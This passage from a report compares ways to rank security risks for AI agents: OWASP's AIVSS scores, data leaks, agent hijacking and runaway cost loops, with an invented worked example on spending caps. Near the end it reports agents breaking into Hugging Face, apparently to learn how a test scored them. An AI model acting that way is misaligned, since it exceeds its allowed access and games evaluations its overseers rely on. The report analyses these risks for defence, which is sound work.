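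OWASP's scoring covers what CVSS leaves out, but it separates the risks poorly. All ten of OWASP's examples score between 7.1 and 10. Even strong safeguards reduce a score by at most a third, so a flaw scored at 10 can't fall below 6.7. OWASP calls this limit provisional. It also warns that the scores only rank the risks and that nobody should average them. A company therefore can't estimate a loss by multiplying the scores by the number of incidents.

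The extension also shows how much a rank depends on the method. Manipulation of an agent's goals corresponds to the top entry in OWASP's agentic list, but it has the lowest score of the ten AIVSS examples. When OWASP surveyed contributors to the scoring system in December 2025, they ranked it among the three most severe risks and put access control violations first. Their average ratings for the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, so they saw no large differences between the risks.

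### Leaks, hijacking or cost first

None of these rankings puts leaks first, although OWASP's LLM list comes close. The best argument for putting them first is that a company can correct a report or stop a loop, but can't take back a disclosure. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode prioritizes preventing leaks.

But secrets differ in how long they stay valuable. A password is useless to a thief once the firm changes it, and the €4.10 price matters less after the next negotiation. Customers' medical records may stay sensitive for decades. The fact that a leak can't be undone is therefore a good reason to put leaks first in a system that holds medical records, but a weaker one in a system with only prices and passwords.

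More named people support putting hijacking first. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Wilson recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limiting what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in the same announcement (OWASP, 2026) that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. A hijacked operator agent could send out the contract, order the wrong glue and run up a bill, so limiting its reach would reduce all three losses.

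Puppala and colleagues offer some support for this. Designs that were more exposed to authorization confusion also tended to be more exposed to hijacked goals and tools, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58. If these correlations were calculated across the eight designs, they are too low to rule out chance, which with eight cases normally takes a correlation above about 0.7. They also can't show that one failure causes the other.

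Containment has gaps too. A research agent can leak a price through an ordinary search query, and a false price can make a comparison wrong without changing what any agent does. Hijacking is also a cause of leaks, sabotage and bills, so a company that lists all four side by side counts some of the damage twice. The case for putting hijacking first is stronger if the list ranks remedies rather than losses, because one design change can prevent several kinds of loss.

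No one who made these rankings explicitly argues that cost should come first. The strongest argument for putting it first is that loops can happen without an attacker, as Khan's catalogue of overspending shows, and that a limit is easy to add. Luo and colleagues note that the defences that work against attacks also work against failures without an attacker. OWASP now recommends spending caps and token-based limits as well as limits on the number of requests.

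But leaks and mistaken reports don't need an attacker either. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents that no outsider had manipulated broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test scored them. An estimate that counts only outside attacks will therefore understate how often agents do harm. Loops are probably more frequent and easier to count than leaks or mistaken reports, but each one usually does less damage.

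### A worked ranking

Suppose the furniture maker runs 10,000 research tasks. The figures in this example are invented. Two tasks leak private data, costing $50,000 each, one sabotaged report costs $80,000, and 40 tasks get stuck in loops. The table shows three versions, which differ only in how much each loop costs.

| Threat | Events | Loops cost $80 each | Loops cost $5,000 each | Loops capped at $20 each |
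|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sabotage | 1 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Loops | 40 | $3,200 | $200,000 | $800 |

The loops rank last because they cost $80 each, far less than the other two threats. If nobody stops them until they reach $5,000 each, they rank first, even though they happen no more often. A $20 cap puts them last again.

Loops rank above leaks once the average loop costs more than $2,500. The largest single loss in Khan's catalogue was about $2,150, so an average of $5,000 would be extreme. But the firm can't rely on $80 either without the cap, which reliably stops each loop at that point.

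To decide what to build first, the firm has to compare each remedy's savings with its cost. Suppose the cap costs $1,000 to build and separating the agents costs $60,000. Separating them would prevent 90% of the loss from leaks and half of the loss from sabotage, saving $130,000.

| Remedy | Price | Saving if loops cost $80 | Saving if loops cost $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap of $20 | $1,000 | $2,400 | $199,200 |
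| Separated agents | $60,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 |

Even when loops cost only $80, the cap saves $2.40 per dollar spent, slightly more than the $2.17 from separation. The cap also takes less time to build, so the firm could reasonably start with it although loops rank last. With the cap in place, the firm still expects to lose $180,000 to leaks and sabotage, so it has as much reason to separate the agents as before.

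The cap looks worse if it interrupts useful research. Suppose 50 legitimate tasks would cost more than $20, and finishing each one by hand costs $100 in staff time. The cap then adds $5,000 in staff costs. After the $1,000 cost of building it is included, the cap saves money over these 10,000 tasks only if loops would otherwise cost more than $170 on average. A higher cap would interrupt fewer tasks but let each loop cost more.

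The ranking of leaks above sabotage is much less certain than it looks in the table. If there were 1.5 leaks per 10,000 tasks instead of two, leaks would cost $75,000 and sabotage would come first. Measured leak rates differ between models by far more than that. Even if the averages were right and the events were independent, sabotage would cost more than leaks in about 38% of batches of 10,000 tasks. The firm would need records from many batches to tell which threat costs more on average. It would learn much sooner how often its agents get stuck, because each batch would usually contain about 28 to 52 loops.

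Averages also leave out how much the firm can afford to lose at once. If a single $80,000 mistake could bankrupt it, the firm might put sabotage first even though leaks cost more on average.
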